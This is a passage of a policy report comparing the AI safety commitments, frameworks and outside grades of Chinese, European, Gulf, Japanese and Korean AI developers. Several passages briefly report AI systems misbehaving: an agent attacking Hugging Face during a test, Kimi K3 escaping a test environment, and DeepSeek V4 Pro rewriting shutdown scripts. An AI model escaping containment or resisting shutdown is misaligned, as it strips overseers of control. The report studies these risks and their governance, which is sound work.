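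A company that trailed its competitors therefore gave up little by signing. If it catches up, it will have to give up more to keep its promise, and the signature will then be useful because journalists can hold the company to it.

### Seoul and Beijing, clause by clause

The China AI Industry Alliance (2024) published its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* in December 2024 with 17 signatories. The uncredited English translation lists the companies under their registered names, so DeepSeek appears as "DeepQuest" and MiniMax as "Xiyu". Moonshot was not among the 17. Another five companies joined in July 2025, according to DGA Group's *AI Summer Update 2025* (2025), and Moonshot may be one of them.

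Singer thought the Seoul text had directly inspired the Chinese one, and some of the wording supports this. Seoul signatories promise to use frontier AI to help address "the world's greatest challenges", while Chinese signatories promise to help with "the most pressing challenges faced by society". Singer also wrote that both sets of companies promised red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find its faults) to identify severe threats. The Chinese text includes red-teaming but doesn't mention severe threats.

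**Testing.** Under the Seoul text, a company assesses risks before it deploys a model and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It should also consider results from outside evaluators. Under the Chinese text, specialists should test a model before a release or update, giving priority to its general reasoning and its performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. Such tests are useful for a company that supplies hospitals, but they would not necessarily reveal that a model also gives sound advice to someone growing a pathogen. Because they take place after training, they also come too late to stop an agent that escapes during it.

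**Transparency.** The Chinese and Seoul commitments are closer here, as both ask companies to tell the public what a model can do and where it falls short. Chinese signatories can do this in model documentation or service agreements, and must also disclose their safety measures. Seoul signatories must publish a whole safety framework and explain how outsiders take part in assessing risks. They may withhold details that would increase the danger or reveal too much commercial information, but should share more with trusted parties such as their home governments.

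**Open-source models.** The Chinese text is better on this point, at least on paper. It tells companies to adopt "appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives", a line that Singer also picked out. The Seoul text mentions weights only in terms of protecting them from theft before release, and has no clause on what happens after a company publishes them. The word "appropriate" lets a Chinese company decide that very little is needed, but the clause does raise the subject, which was the main one for DeepSeek and Alibaba.

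Seoul signatories must set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, explain how they chose them, and say what they will do if a model reaches one. "In the extreme", they promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. The Chinese text has no such promise. Its nearest equivalent is a commitment to define "realistic safety risk baselines", with no instruction to stop if a model fails to meet them.

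Suppose a company finds that its new model can guide a beginner through making a nerve agent. Filters on its servers block these requests, but they won't protect the model if the company publishes the weights as planned. If its Seoul threshold rules out giving beginners that kind of help, the company has to remove the ability, find a safeguard that still works after the weights are downloaded, or keep the weights private. If it can't reduce the risk enough even for the online service, it can't deploy the model at all. Under the Chinese text, the same company would have to test the model, take some measure it considered appropriate, and describe the risk in the documentation, but it could then publish the weights.

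One weakness of the Seoul promise is that each company sets its own thresholds and could set them so high that it would never have to stop. But it would have to publish them, and a company would be embarrassed to publish a threshold that allowed help with nerve agents.

Singer suggested that Beijing might have found red lines too restrictive. The government wanted AI to help the economy, and was trying to show that it would not crack down on AI as it had on technology companies a few years earlier. That is plausible, though the companies may have disliked red lines just as much.

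Unlike the Seoul commitments, the Chinese ones were made to an alliance that works under the guidance of China's industry ministry. According to Singer, recommendations from the alliance's working groups in 2019 and 2020 later formed the basis of rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A Chinese company might take a mild promise to the alliance more seriously than a strict one to two foreign governments, because the mild one could become law.

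### A new version that dropped a phrase

In July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Chinese state institutes and universities released an expanded version, the China AI Safety Commitment Framework. According to DGA Group, it added provisions on international cooperation and frontier risks.

In the 2024 version, the sixth commitment was to study "uncontrollable elements" in agents and in AI with a physical body. The 2025 version replaces this with a commitment to guard against the abuse of AI in high-risk situations. The change made the Chinese commitments firmer on misuse but removed the only phrase that came close to addressing loss of control. The timing is odd, because TC260 made preventing loss of control a governing principle shortly afterward. The drafters may have just been tidying up a clumsy list, but if they meant to avoid the subject, their approach was at odds with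 the regulator's.

The English wording also changed from "safety teams" to "security and safety teams", but the Chinese word was *anquan* both times. Anyone comparing only the English versions would think the companies had taken on a new duty.

*Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) described DeepSeek as "conspicuously absent" from this second round. A reader objected in a comment below the article that the new framework was a plan for later work, which companies had not yet signed, and that DeepSeek had just disclosed how it was carrying out the commitments from the first round. The framework's preamble partly supports this objection, because it presents the text as an initiative of the members of the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of universities and research institutes. DeepSeek's absence from the framework is therefore poor evidence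 that the company had lost interest.

### A questionnaire and a code with a law behind it

The G7 countries agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023, through talks that Japan had begun in Hiroshima. The risks it covers include help with weapons, attacks on computer systems, and models that copy themselves or train other models. In February 2025 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, opened a public questionnaire on how companies apply the code.

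Of the 13 companies that initially promised to answer, six were American and seven were Japanese, including NTT, Preferred Networks and SoftBank Corp., the telecoms subsidiary of Masayoshi Son's group. Mistral was not among them, although France belongs to the G7.

Answering a questionnaire is less of a commitment than setting a threshold, because a company can comply by accurately describing weak precautions. For most of the Japanese firms, though, the questionnaire was the only one of the five schemes they joined, and it gives outsiders a written account to compare with later ones.

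The EU's code of practice goes much further. Its safety chapter commits signatories to always examine four risks, including loss of control, and to go ahead with a model only if they judge the risks acceptable. The second commitment is close to the Seoul promise, and companies again set their own criteria, but a regulator reads the result. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break the AI Act up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

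Most of the European companies on the list signed up only to the chapters on transparency and copyright. The safety chapter applies only to the handful of companies with models above the Act's systemic-risk threshold, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #59*. Among American companies, Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and find another way to prove that it does. The law firm Simmons & Simmons explained in its *AI View* (2025) that signing reduces paperwork and gives a company more legal certainty, though not immunity. These benefits are enough reason for Mistral to sign, whatever Mensch thinks of the chapter's contents.

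### The Paris Call

Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call on 9 November 2026. The version in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) refers to risks from "growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". It also covers misuse of AI for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Developers "commit" to disclosing known risks and to fail-safe mechanisms that can shut a model down, including during training and internal use. The coverage of training and internal use is new. OpenAI's agent attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any release, and neither the Chinese commitments nor DeepSeek's later release levels would have required anyone to be able to stop it. Developers also commit to supporting outside evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

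They make no commitments on open weights. They "acknowledge" the risk from people who remove safeguards, and the importance of addressing it while keeping the benefits of openness. The shutdown promise covers only operations "within their control", so it excludes copies that customers have downloaded. Mistral, Hugging Face and Black Forest Labs all publish models, and could sign this without changing how they do it.

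An earlier statement, signed only by governments, was stricter. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called in September for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body. The Paris Call, issued seven weeks later with companies involved, cites that statement approvingly but calls for testing only where appropriate. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the declaration also sets no shared risk limits, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it. Bahrain's government signed, but no company from China, the Gulf or Korea did.

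Official versions of the declaration list different signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies, including Sakana AI. The Dutch list, published the following day, adds Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone but omits Sakana. Canada's page describes the statement as open to new endorsements, which explains the extra countries but not the missing company. Sakana may have withdrawn, or its omission may be a clerical error.

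The text also varies. The version on the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) page and the Dutch version both list "verification" among the results that signatories urgently want, but Canada's version omits the word. A word in the preamble isn't binding, but verification is the hardest part of any agreement to slow down AI, so it would be useful to know who wanted it included and who didn't.

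### What leaders signed in their own names

The lists of people who signed open statements are a better guide to what leaders think than company commitments are, because a person who signs a statement is mainly declaring a belief, while a company that signs a commitment is promising to follow a procedure.

The best known is the one-sentence statement of May 2023, organised by the Center for AI Safety, which put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis signed it, as did Zhang Ya-Qin, a professor at Tsinghua in China. None of the company leaders in the first chapter's table seems to have signed. This means little for the leaders of Mistral, which was about a month old, and DeepSeek, which did not yet exist. But Robin Li, Pony Ma and Ren Zhengfei had been running large companies for more than twenty years.

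In March 2023 Emad Mostaque, then chief executive of Stability AI in London, had already signed a more demanding document, an open letter that asked developers to pause training of the most powerful systems for six months. Stability made image generators and was not a leader in language models, so a pause would have disrupted its work less than OpenAI's.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are meetings of Chinese and Western scientists that began in England in October 2023 and have produced several declarations. Most signatories are academics, but some are former executives, such as Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhang Hongjiang. The March 2024 declaration from Beijing sets out red lines that no AI system should cross: copying or improving itself without explicit human approval and help, seeking power, helping people build weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious cyberattacks on its own,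 and deceiving its makers about its abilities.

Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, appears to have signed the Beijing declaration. If so, he is the clearest case of a serving head of a Chinese model company personally signing a warning about loss of control, and he did it two months before Zhipu signed in Seoul. His signature would mean more than the company's, because the Seoul text never mentions loss of control. It would also raise an awkward question about whether Zhipu's self-improvement loop has the explicit human approval that the declaration calls for. Tang Jie said in September 2026 that people reviewed every high-risk change in the loop, so the answer depends on how Zhipu handled the other changes.

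The October 2025 statement, which Zhang Ya-Qin also signed, called for a conditional ban on developing superintelligence. Eddie Wu had announced superintelligence as Alibaba's goal four weeks earlier, and Masayoshi Son says he was born to bring it about, so signing would have contradicted their stated aims. Altman and Amodei didn't sign either. The split over the 2025 statement was therefore between people who run AI companies and people who don't, whereas the 2023 statement was signed by American leaders but not by most of their foreign counterparts.

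In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees and executives of leading AI companies signed a call for an international framework that could deliberately slow frontier development (Hsiao 2026, *AI researchers urge international safeguards*). A foreign chief executive's signature on that call would mean more than one on the 2023 statement, because slower development would hold back the signer's own company.

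The Paris Call falls between the two kinds of document. According to the Dutch government, the chief executives signed it alongside heads of state and government. Mistral's signature therefore commits Mensch more directly than a form signed by the legal department would, and the text lists loss of control among the dangers.

### Why Zhipu signed in Seoul and not in Paris

Zhipu had a lot to gain abroad when it signed in May 2024. It was a young company that wanted foreign investors and customers, and that same month the press reported an investment by a fund belonging to Saudi Aramco, the state oil company. Signing carried little political risk at home because China had signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety six months earlier. If Zhang Peng did sign the red lines in March, he may have done so because he agreed with the text.

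The Chinese commitments were easier to sign. Sixteen other companies were signing and a ministry backed the alliance, so a company that refused would have had to explain why. The text went further than the Seoul commitments on data security, infrastructure and open-source models, but it left out the promise to stop.

By November 2026 Zhipu had less to gain from Western goodwill, because the United States had put it on a trade blacklist in January 2025. Signing the Paris Call would also have meant accepting a text that its own government had not signed. Macron may not have invited Zhipu. Its absence from the signatories is therefore weak evidence that the company had become less worried, particularly given Tang's July letter on controlling superintelligence.

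### Why Mistral signs what Mensch disbelieves

Mistral probably had more to lose by refusing each commitment than by signing it, though the reasons differ. The Seoul text may not cover its models. Signing the EU code makes it easier to deal with a law it has to obey anyway. The Paris Call came from the French president, whose support matters to a company that markets itself on European independence. It commits Mistral to being able to shut down the models it runs itself, even during training, but lets it keep publishing weights.

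Mensch can also sign all three without contradicting himself very much, since he can doubt that AI will cause extinction and still want an off switch. By late September he was telling CNBC that companies needed systems to contain their agents, and the shutdown promise is a version of that.

Signing the extinction statement requires no tests or paperwork, only agreement with what it says. Mensch has told reporters that he doesn't believe it, so his missing signature is consistent with the rest of his public record. Liang Wenfeng and Yang Zhilin have said much less in public, so a missing signature from either could mean disbelief, caution, or only that nobody asked him.

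Mensch signed the Paris Call voluntarily, which makes it harder for him to dismiss extreme risks again, as he did in Delhi. The EU code already listed loss of control when he spoke there, but that list came with a law that Mistral had to follow.

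## Have the companies done what they promised?

Most have not. Eight companies from China, Europe, the Gulf and Korea signed the Seoul commitments, agreeing to publish a safety framework by February 2025. In December 2025 METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, listed the companies with a published frontier safety policy. The list included only two of the eight, Naver and G42, but ten of the twelve signatories from the United States and Canada. Naver has since replaced its framework with a milder one.

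| Signatory | Framework | Thresholds for severe risks? | What happens when a model reaches one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naver | 2024; version 2.0 on 7 July 2026 | Partly in 2024, none in 2026 | 2024: no deployment in the riskiest cases |
| G42 | February 2025 | Yes, for biological threats and cyberattacks | Tighter limits on use and stronger security |
| Samsung | Around February 2025 | No | No rule |
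| Zhipu | November 2026, guidance written with Concordia AI | Yes, from a shared Chinese framework | Extra precautions at an early-warning level; a red line is unacceptable |
| Mistral | None published by June 2026 | None known | None known |
| TII, MiniMax and 01.AI | None on METR's list | None known | None known |

### One dangerous model under three frameworks

G42, Naver and Samsung would respond very differently if they discovered that their new model could guide a beginner through growing a dangerous pathogen.

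G42 released its framework days before the deadline, as The National's *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches new AI safety framework amid global concern* (2025) reported. METR and SaferAI, a non-profit that rates such frameworks, helped to write it. G42's public summary lists help with biological weapons as one of its thresholds. A model that reaches a threshold needs stricter safeguards for deployment and security, each of which has four levels. The deployment levels add monitoring and filters, then adversarial testing and release in phases. The security levels cover protection against theft of the model's weights, and only the lowest mentions open-source release. A model that reached the biological weapons threshold would therefore presumably have to stay closed, a real restriction for a company that publishes some of its models. But the summary gives no test score at which a model counts as dangerous,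 so an outsider could not tell from it whether G42 had applied the rule.

G42 also listed autonomous operation and advanced manipulation, but only as possible future additions. In December 2026, Peng Xiao warned that AI was getting harder to control, a danger for which his company's summary sets no threshold. In a press release, G42 promised annual external reviews and a transparency report, which could show whether it has since set one.

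Naver's original framework was more ambitious about loss of control. Naver (2024) defined the danger as AI "causing severe disempowerment of the human species" and planned to assess its most capable systems every three months, or sooner if performance rose sixfold. It suggested computing power as a rough measure of performance. Few developers multiply their computing power by six in three months, so assessments would usually have followed the three-month schedule. The rule did not specify which test results would be unacceptable.

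Naver was firmer on misuse. It ruled out deploying a special-purpose system that needed strong guardrails, and gave biochemical weapons as its example of a special use. It would also hold back a general-purpose system until the guardrails were in place. Under these rules, the pathogen model would have stayed off the market until Naver had dealt with the problem.

Naver's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026) drops the loss-of-control category and its three-month reviews. Naver now assesses services instead of models, based on their field, how widely people use them and how much harm they could do. High-impact services in fields that Korean law treats as high-risk get the strictest treatment, with an impact assessment before launch and further tests afterwards. A general chatbot running the pathogen model would probably fall into the middle category, for which Naver promises safety measures "suited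 to the service context". Naver still checks each service against its own safety standards, but no category requires it to withhold a service.

The change makes some sense because Naver's services increasingly combine models from several developers, and a fault can come from the combination. The company also set up an AI Safety Center in March 2026, and its board still makes the final decisions on safety. But the Seoul promise was about thresholds for severe risks, and Naver came closer to keeping it in 2024 than it does now. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally.

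Samsung Electronics' *AI Safety Framework* is about AI that runs on phones and other consumer devices. Samsung's testers measure toxicity, bias and truthfulness, and attack the model in an isolated environment. If they find a fault, the developers can retrain the model or choose a safer one. The framework sets no level of danger at which Samsung must stop, so it would not settle what to do with the pathogen model.

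Samsung Electronics' *AI Ethics* says the company announced the framework to meet the Seoul AI Business Pledge, a separate promise from the same summit. The document may suit Samsung's products, since a model small enough for a phone is unlikely to be much use to a terrorist, but it doesn't do what Samsung promised in the frontier commitments.

### A shared list of red lines

In July 2025, Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework as an example for other developers. It includes a list of dangers, so Chinese developers do not each have to write their own. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) explains that the framework's yellow lines are early warnings. A developer whose model approaches one should add protection and oversight before continuing. Crossing a red line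 can lead to limits on further development or release.

One red line for biology is a model making harmful agents easier to acquire and spread. Testers check for this ability with two sets of biology problems, WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench. A high score does not prove that a model could help a real attacker, so the framework also covers where the model will run and who might misuse it. For example, a model that can plan a virology experiment is less dangerous on a hospital's locked server than as a free download.

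In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the laboratory applied the method to existing models in seven areas, including cyberattacks, self-replication, deception and collusion between AI systems. No model crossed a red line, but most crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated the report in February. The 2025 result was reassuring about the models of that summer but provides little evidence about those released since.

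The framework's second version has red lines for cyberattacks, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. Zhipu adopted them in November 2026, and DeepSeek referred to them in its December policy, ChinaTechNews noted. A shared list makes it harder for a company to leave out a danger it would rather not address. Each company still decides whether its model has reached a line, so two companies could test the same model and disagree.

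### Zhipu delays a model, then publishes it

Zhipu showed restraint most clearly before it had a framework, when it restricted early access to its GLM-5.3 model. It announced the open-weight model on 14 August 2026 and said it was almost as good at coding and cybersecurity as the best public American models. At first only trusted partners could use it, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). Zhipu also released a service that uses the model to find weaknesses in software, which gave defenders a chance to fix some of them first.

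A Concordia AI researcher quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) knew of no Chinese developer before Zhipu that had publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying the release of a model's weights. Zhipu added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to refuse malicious tasks.

The delay lasted less than nine weeks. By 13 October anyone could download GLM-5.3, and Anthropic had published a report calling it a major cyberattack risk for that reason, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). Anthropic sells a competing closed model, so it had an interest in saying this, but Zhipu's screening and monitoring don't cover downloaded copies. The delay is still good evidence that Zhipu took the danger seriously, because Zhipu postponed the release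 that would attract the most users.

Zhipu's framework followed in November, 21 months after the Seoul deadline. Five of its named contributors work for Concordia AI and three for Zhipu. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) concludes that, because a developer cannot monitor or recall published weights, tests should flag an open model at a lower level of capability than a closed one. A closed model's developer can catch some misuse after release, so it can work with a smaller safety margin.

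They left loss of control out of their list of risks, even though they adopted red lines for it, because they said there was no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. They promised to add it if such evidence appeared, and some may already exist. When Concordia AI tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro that month, the model rewrote shutdown scripts more than three times as often without server guardrails as with them. If the guardrails suppress this behaviour and downloaded copies lack them, publishing the weights makes the behaviour more likely in use. The evidence is weak, since the model often recognised the tests, but it weighs against leaving loss of control off the list.

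The omission is also odd because Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, wrote in July that research on controlling superintelligence had to keep pace with efforts to build it. The document is mostly guidance for anyone who publishes model weights. It would better fulfil the Seoul promise if Zhipu stated which test results would stop its own next release.

### What Mistral may have shown only to regulators

In June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute listed Mistral as a Seoul signatory with no published framework. Mistral may still have written one, because the EU code it signed requires a framework for models above the systemic-risk threshold. The developer gives the framework to the EU's AI Office but does not always have to publish it in full. European officials may therefore know what Mistral would do with the pathogen model, but its customers and the people who download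 its weights do not.

### Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot

None of these three companies signed the Seoul commitments, so none has broken a promise to publish a framework. Alibaba and Tencent did sign the Chinese industry commitments, which include having safety teams, testing models before release and taking appropriate measures for open models.

Alibaba has done some of this. The Future of Life Institute credited it with safety work in both the team that builds its Qwen models and the company's security team, and praised it for disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. In September 2025 Alibaba released Qwen3Guard, a family of small models that sort requests and answers into safe, controversial and unsafe. Qwen3Guard is also open, so a bank that runs a downloaded model can run the filter beside it, but the filter is optional and doesn't stop a criminal who leaves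 it out.

Tencent has published AI-Infra-Guard, a tool that scans AI software for known weaknesses and tests whether a model's refusals can be bypassed. It protects users from attackers, which is *anquan* in the sense of security. In 2025 Moonshot tested its Kimi K2 model with automated attacks, including requests for help with crimes, and reported the results alongside those of other open models. None of these measures sets a level of danger at which the company would not release a model.

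That matters most for Moonshot, whose Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher on the October 2026 Artificial Analysis index than any other model from the companies covered here. Security researchers also reported in summer 2026 that an earlier version, Kimi K3, had escaped from a test environment.

### What the outside grades measure

For its summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute gathered evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to whistleblowing. Seven outside experts gave letter grades in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged them on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). Of the nine companies graded, Anthropic scored highest with 2.66 and Mistral lowest with 0.33. Zhipu scored 0.88, Alibaba 0.87 and DeepSeek 0.47. The index did not cover Tencent, Moonshot or any company from the Gulf, Japan or Korea.

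The usual objection is that such an index rewards companies for publishing documents, especially in English. The institute itself wrote that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice. It tried to be fair to Chinese companies by giving the seven experts a guide to China's rules, and one of the experts, Yi Zeng, works in Beijing.

The grades give the objection some support. On current harms, which relies more on tests of how models behave, Zhipu and Alibaba got a C-, just behind OpenAI's C and ahead of Meta's D-. On risk assessment, which depends heavily on what companies disclose, both got an F, while OpenAI got a C+. Zhipu and Alibaba's practice may therefore be better than their overall scores suggest. The argument is weaker for Mistral, which also failed on current harms.

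The index is also out of date for China. The experts graded Zhipu before it delayed GLM-5.3 and published its framework, and they graded DeepSeek before it wrote its policy.

Other researchers grade only the frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that every company it rated scored below 25 percent on defining its risk tolerance, because companies used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Most scored near zero on plans to find dangers nobody had thought of yet. For loss of control, companies typically described research questions instead of precautions. These ratings measure what a company has promised on paper, so a company could score well without following its framework.

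Concordia AI avoids that problem by testing models directly. The main objection is that it has several roles. It helped write the red lines that DeepSeek refers to, wrote a framework with Zhipu, and took a fee from DeepSeek for an assessment. An organisation that depends on access to developers has reasons to be gentle with them. Concordia did publish embarrassing results about DeepSeek, including those on shutdown.

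### Do leaders who talk about danger do more about it?

The index describes how each company's leaders talk about extreme risks, but their statements also count towards the company's grade. In the area called information sharing, companies get credit for leaders' statements, for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing its October 2025 call for a conditional ban on superintelligence. Zhipu was the only one of these four companies to answer the survey. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, also signed the call, according to the institute, which is unusual for someone who runs an AI company. To let us compare what leaders say with how their companies are graded, the last column of the table leaves out information sharing. It is a rough average of the other five letter grades, converted to numbers on the institute's scale.

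| Company | Leaders and staff on extreme risks, by June 2026 | Overall score | Without information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Leaders increasingly engaged | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| DeepSeek | Staff slightly more engaged than before | 0.47 | 0.14 |
| Alibaba | Rarely engaged | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Mistral | Dismissive | 0.33 | 0 |

The companies are listed in order of how much they talk about catastrophic risk, and their overall scores follow nearly the same order, with only DeepSeek and Alibaba swapped. This is very weak evidence of a link between talk and scores, because four of the 24 possible orders match at least this closely, so it would happen by chance one time in six. Leaving information sharing out of the scores also moves Alibaba ahead of Zhipu, and the chance of an equally good match rises to nine in 24.

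The evidence from American companies is also mixed. The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all warned of extinction, and their companies have the three best scores. But Elon Musk has warned of it for more than a decade, and his company, xAI, got an F.

In Korea and the Gulf, companies wrote about catastrophic risk before their leaders spoke about it, or without their leaders doing so. Naver wrote about the disempowerment of the human species while its founder was warning about culture and dependence. G42 set its thresholds 22 months before Peng's speech in Dubai. Both companies had outside reasons to write these documents. Korea co-hosted the summit where Naver signed, and G42 was trying to persuade Washington to trust it with American chips.

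A better test would follow each company over time, because a company's government and business change less from year to year than they differ from its competitors'. Peng and Tang have now said clearly that people need to keep control of AI. If G42 adds a threshold for autonomous operation, or Zhipu puts loss of control back on its list of risks, that would be some evidence that their leaders' statements affect what the companies do.

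## Do politics, business interests or weaker models explain the differences from US leaders?

Being behind US companies explains most of the refusals to slow down, but much less of why so few leaders outside the United States talk about extinction. Political limits matter in China, mainly for anyone who wants the whole country to slow down. Some leaders think the danger is small. Part of the difference also comes from what journalists record and translate.

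### The answers to the September call

| Region | Answer to the call to slow down | Reason given | Political limits on speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Eric Xu, Huawei: speed up | China is behind and feels the risks less | Strong |
| Europe | Arthur Mensch, Mistral: no plans to slow down | The American debate covers up negligence | Weak |
| Gulf | Faisal Al Bannai, TII: dismissed the idea | Everyone is going full steam ahead | Strong, since the state owns the developers |
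| Japan | Masayoshi Son, SoftBank: not in favour | Technical progress will solve the problems | Weak |
| Korea | Kim Sung-hoon, Upstage: build self-evolving AI first | Slowing down would make the gap permanent | Weak |
| United States | Altman, Musk and Hassabis in favour; Zuckerberg and Huang against | For: safety work needs time. Against: companies and markets can manage | Weak |

Leaders in Paris, Tokyo and Seoul can criticise their governments freely, and they gave much the same answer as Xu, so political limits can't be the only cause. The table is less useful for choosing between business interests and weaker models, because every region outside the United States has both a commercial reason to catch up and weaker models. To separate the two, we need cases where they would lead to different answers.

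### Political limits

Chinese authorities do not seem to treat AI catastrophe as a forbidden subject. If they did, Chinese editors would cut it from the foreign essays they translate. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) describes a study of 61 mainland articles and posts about four Western essays on superintelligence, including Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). Of the 61, 85 percent summarised the essay without taking a side, but only 43 percent mentioned competition between the United States and China, a central theme of all four essays. The financial site Wallstreetcn published a nearly complete translation of Amodei's essay but left out the paragraph that singled out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat.

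So editors cut mentions of the Party but kept the discussion of danger. The study's author thought they were probably censoring themselves rather than following orders. A chief executive may still be more cautious than an editor on the same subject, because the executive needs a licence to launch a model.

Governments can also influence executives through favours. Amodei and Altman went ahead with the call to slow down despite President Trump's opposition, but Jensen Huang of Nvidia sided with Trump. On 14 September, Trump phoned Huang while he was on stage at the All-In Summit, and the two men rejected the warnings together (Scribner, 2026, *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call*). Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026) had noted in July that Huang's good relations with the administration coincided with permission to resume some chip exports to China.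 Huang was free to disagree with Trump, but he had a good business reason not to.

### The interests of companies that are catching up

If business interests explain the differences, we would expect companies that are behind to reject a slowdown, companies in the lead to accept one more easily, and chip sellers in any country to dislike one. Most of the table fits this pattern, including Huang and Xu, whose companies both sell AI hardware.

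Son's position is harder to explain by commercial motives. His largest AI investment is in OpenAI, a leading company whose chief executive, Altman, backed the call, yet Son opposed it. SoftBank's debts may explain why. But if Altman's support and Son's opposition both count as evidence of commercial motives, almost no answer could count against that explanation. Actions that go against a company's commercial interests are a better test. Zhipu's decision to hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 is one such action, and it counts against a purely commercial explanation.

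Commercial interests also predict opposition to a slowdown better than they predict denial of the danger, since Xu and Son oppose a slowdown without denying that AI is dangerous.

Companies that are behind may also expect others to do the safety work. In *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), Martin Chorzempa, an economist at the Peterson Institute in Washington, says that Chinese developers see themselves as fast followers and think they can build on American work on alignment and security. This is reasonable for training methods that the Americans publish, but less so for safeguards that run on a company's own servers, because most Chinese developers let people download their models and run them elsewhere.

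### Zilan Qian on what American laboratories see

Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab gives the clearest independent version of the argument that weaker models explain the difference. Qian suggested to the *Wall Street Journal*, in the remark that Stan set beside Xu's answer, that American laboratories may encounter more of the dangers because they are closer to the frontier. Unlike Xu, Qian did not conclude from this that China should speed up.

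If Qian is right, Chinese leaders should worry more as their models improve, and the most advanced developer should worry most. DeepSeek's December 2026 policy fits the first prediction, because the company's models had improved a great deal. But the policy also followed a failing grade from the Future of Life Institute, Concordia AI's tests, and Chinese and European documents on loss of control, any of which could have prompted it.

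Moonshot is a better test of the second prediction because it has the strongest Chinese model and has had its own incident. Thorbecke recounted how Kimi K3 exploited a loophole in its test environment. Yet Moonshot has not said publicly how dangerous a model would have to be for the company to hold it back. Yang Zhilin's remark that fear must not halt progress came months before the incident, so he may think differently now.

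The timing also shows that weaker models explain little of the long-standing difference over extinction. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed the statement on extinction in May 2023, two months after OpenAI released GPT-4. Chinese developers passed GPT-4's level long ago, so if experience with a model that good were enough to make people fear extinction, Chinese leaders would have had time to become afraid. Weaker models may explain more of the reaction to the September call, which Amodei based on events of that summer.

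Chinese executives could read about those events. On 24 July the website of *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theory journal, explained the attack on Hugging Face to general readers. It compared OpenAI's agents to an exam candidate who leaves the hall and searches the teacher's desk for the answers. But engineers who find such behaviour in their own company's logs will probably take it more seriously than those who only read about it. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, a discussion from the same month, made a similar point about the Chinese government. He thought it saw AI as a normal technology but could change its mind if it encountered something much scarier.

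### Self-improvement under other names

Qian's second argument, in the 2026 ChinaTalk essay *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, is that Americans and Chinese researchers tend to mean different things by self-improving AI. Americans usually imagine it purely as software, while Chinese researchers more often picture a machine that learns from the physical world. Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, described this idea before the company's stock-market listing. In his account, developers first build a "brain" that understands language and images, then give it "hands and feet" so that it can predict what an action will do, carry it out and learn from the result (Kyle Chan's translation).

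Robots and real experiments are slow, so someone who expects AGI to come from them has less reason to fear a sudden intelligence explosion. But the AI would be practised at acting in the world by the time it became very capable, so this path isn't obviously safer.

Qian also found that Chinese developers were doing what Americans would call recursive self-improvement but didn't use the term. In September 2025 the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, described a system that fed records of its agents' work back into training and discovered more than 100 new designs for neural networks in two days. In February 2026 MiniMax announced that AI was writing 80 percent of its new code. Qian doesn't think the developers were hiding anything. Automating research and programming is useful to a company whatever it believes about AGI, so it doesn't need to announce a grand theory.

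Qian argues that Chinese laboratories see less danger, but also that they are closer to the feared process of self-improvement than they sound. Both can be true if they run a similar process on weaker models. The second argument makes a founder's silence about self-improvement less reassuring, because the founder may still be working on it.

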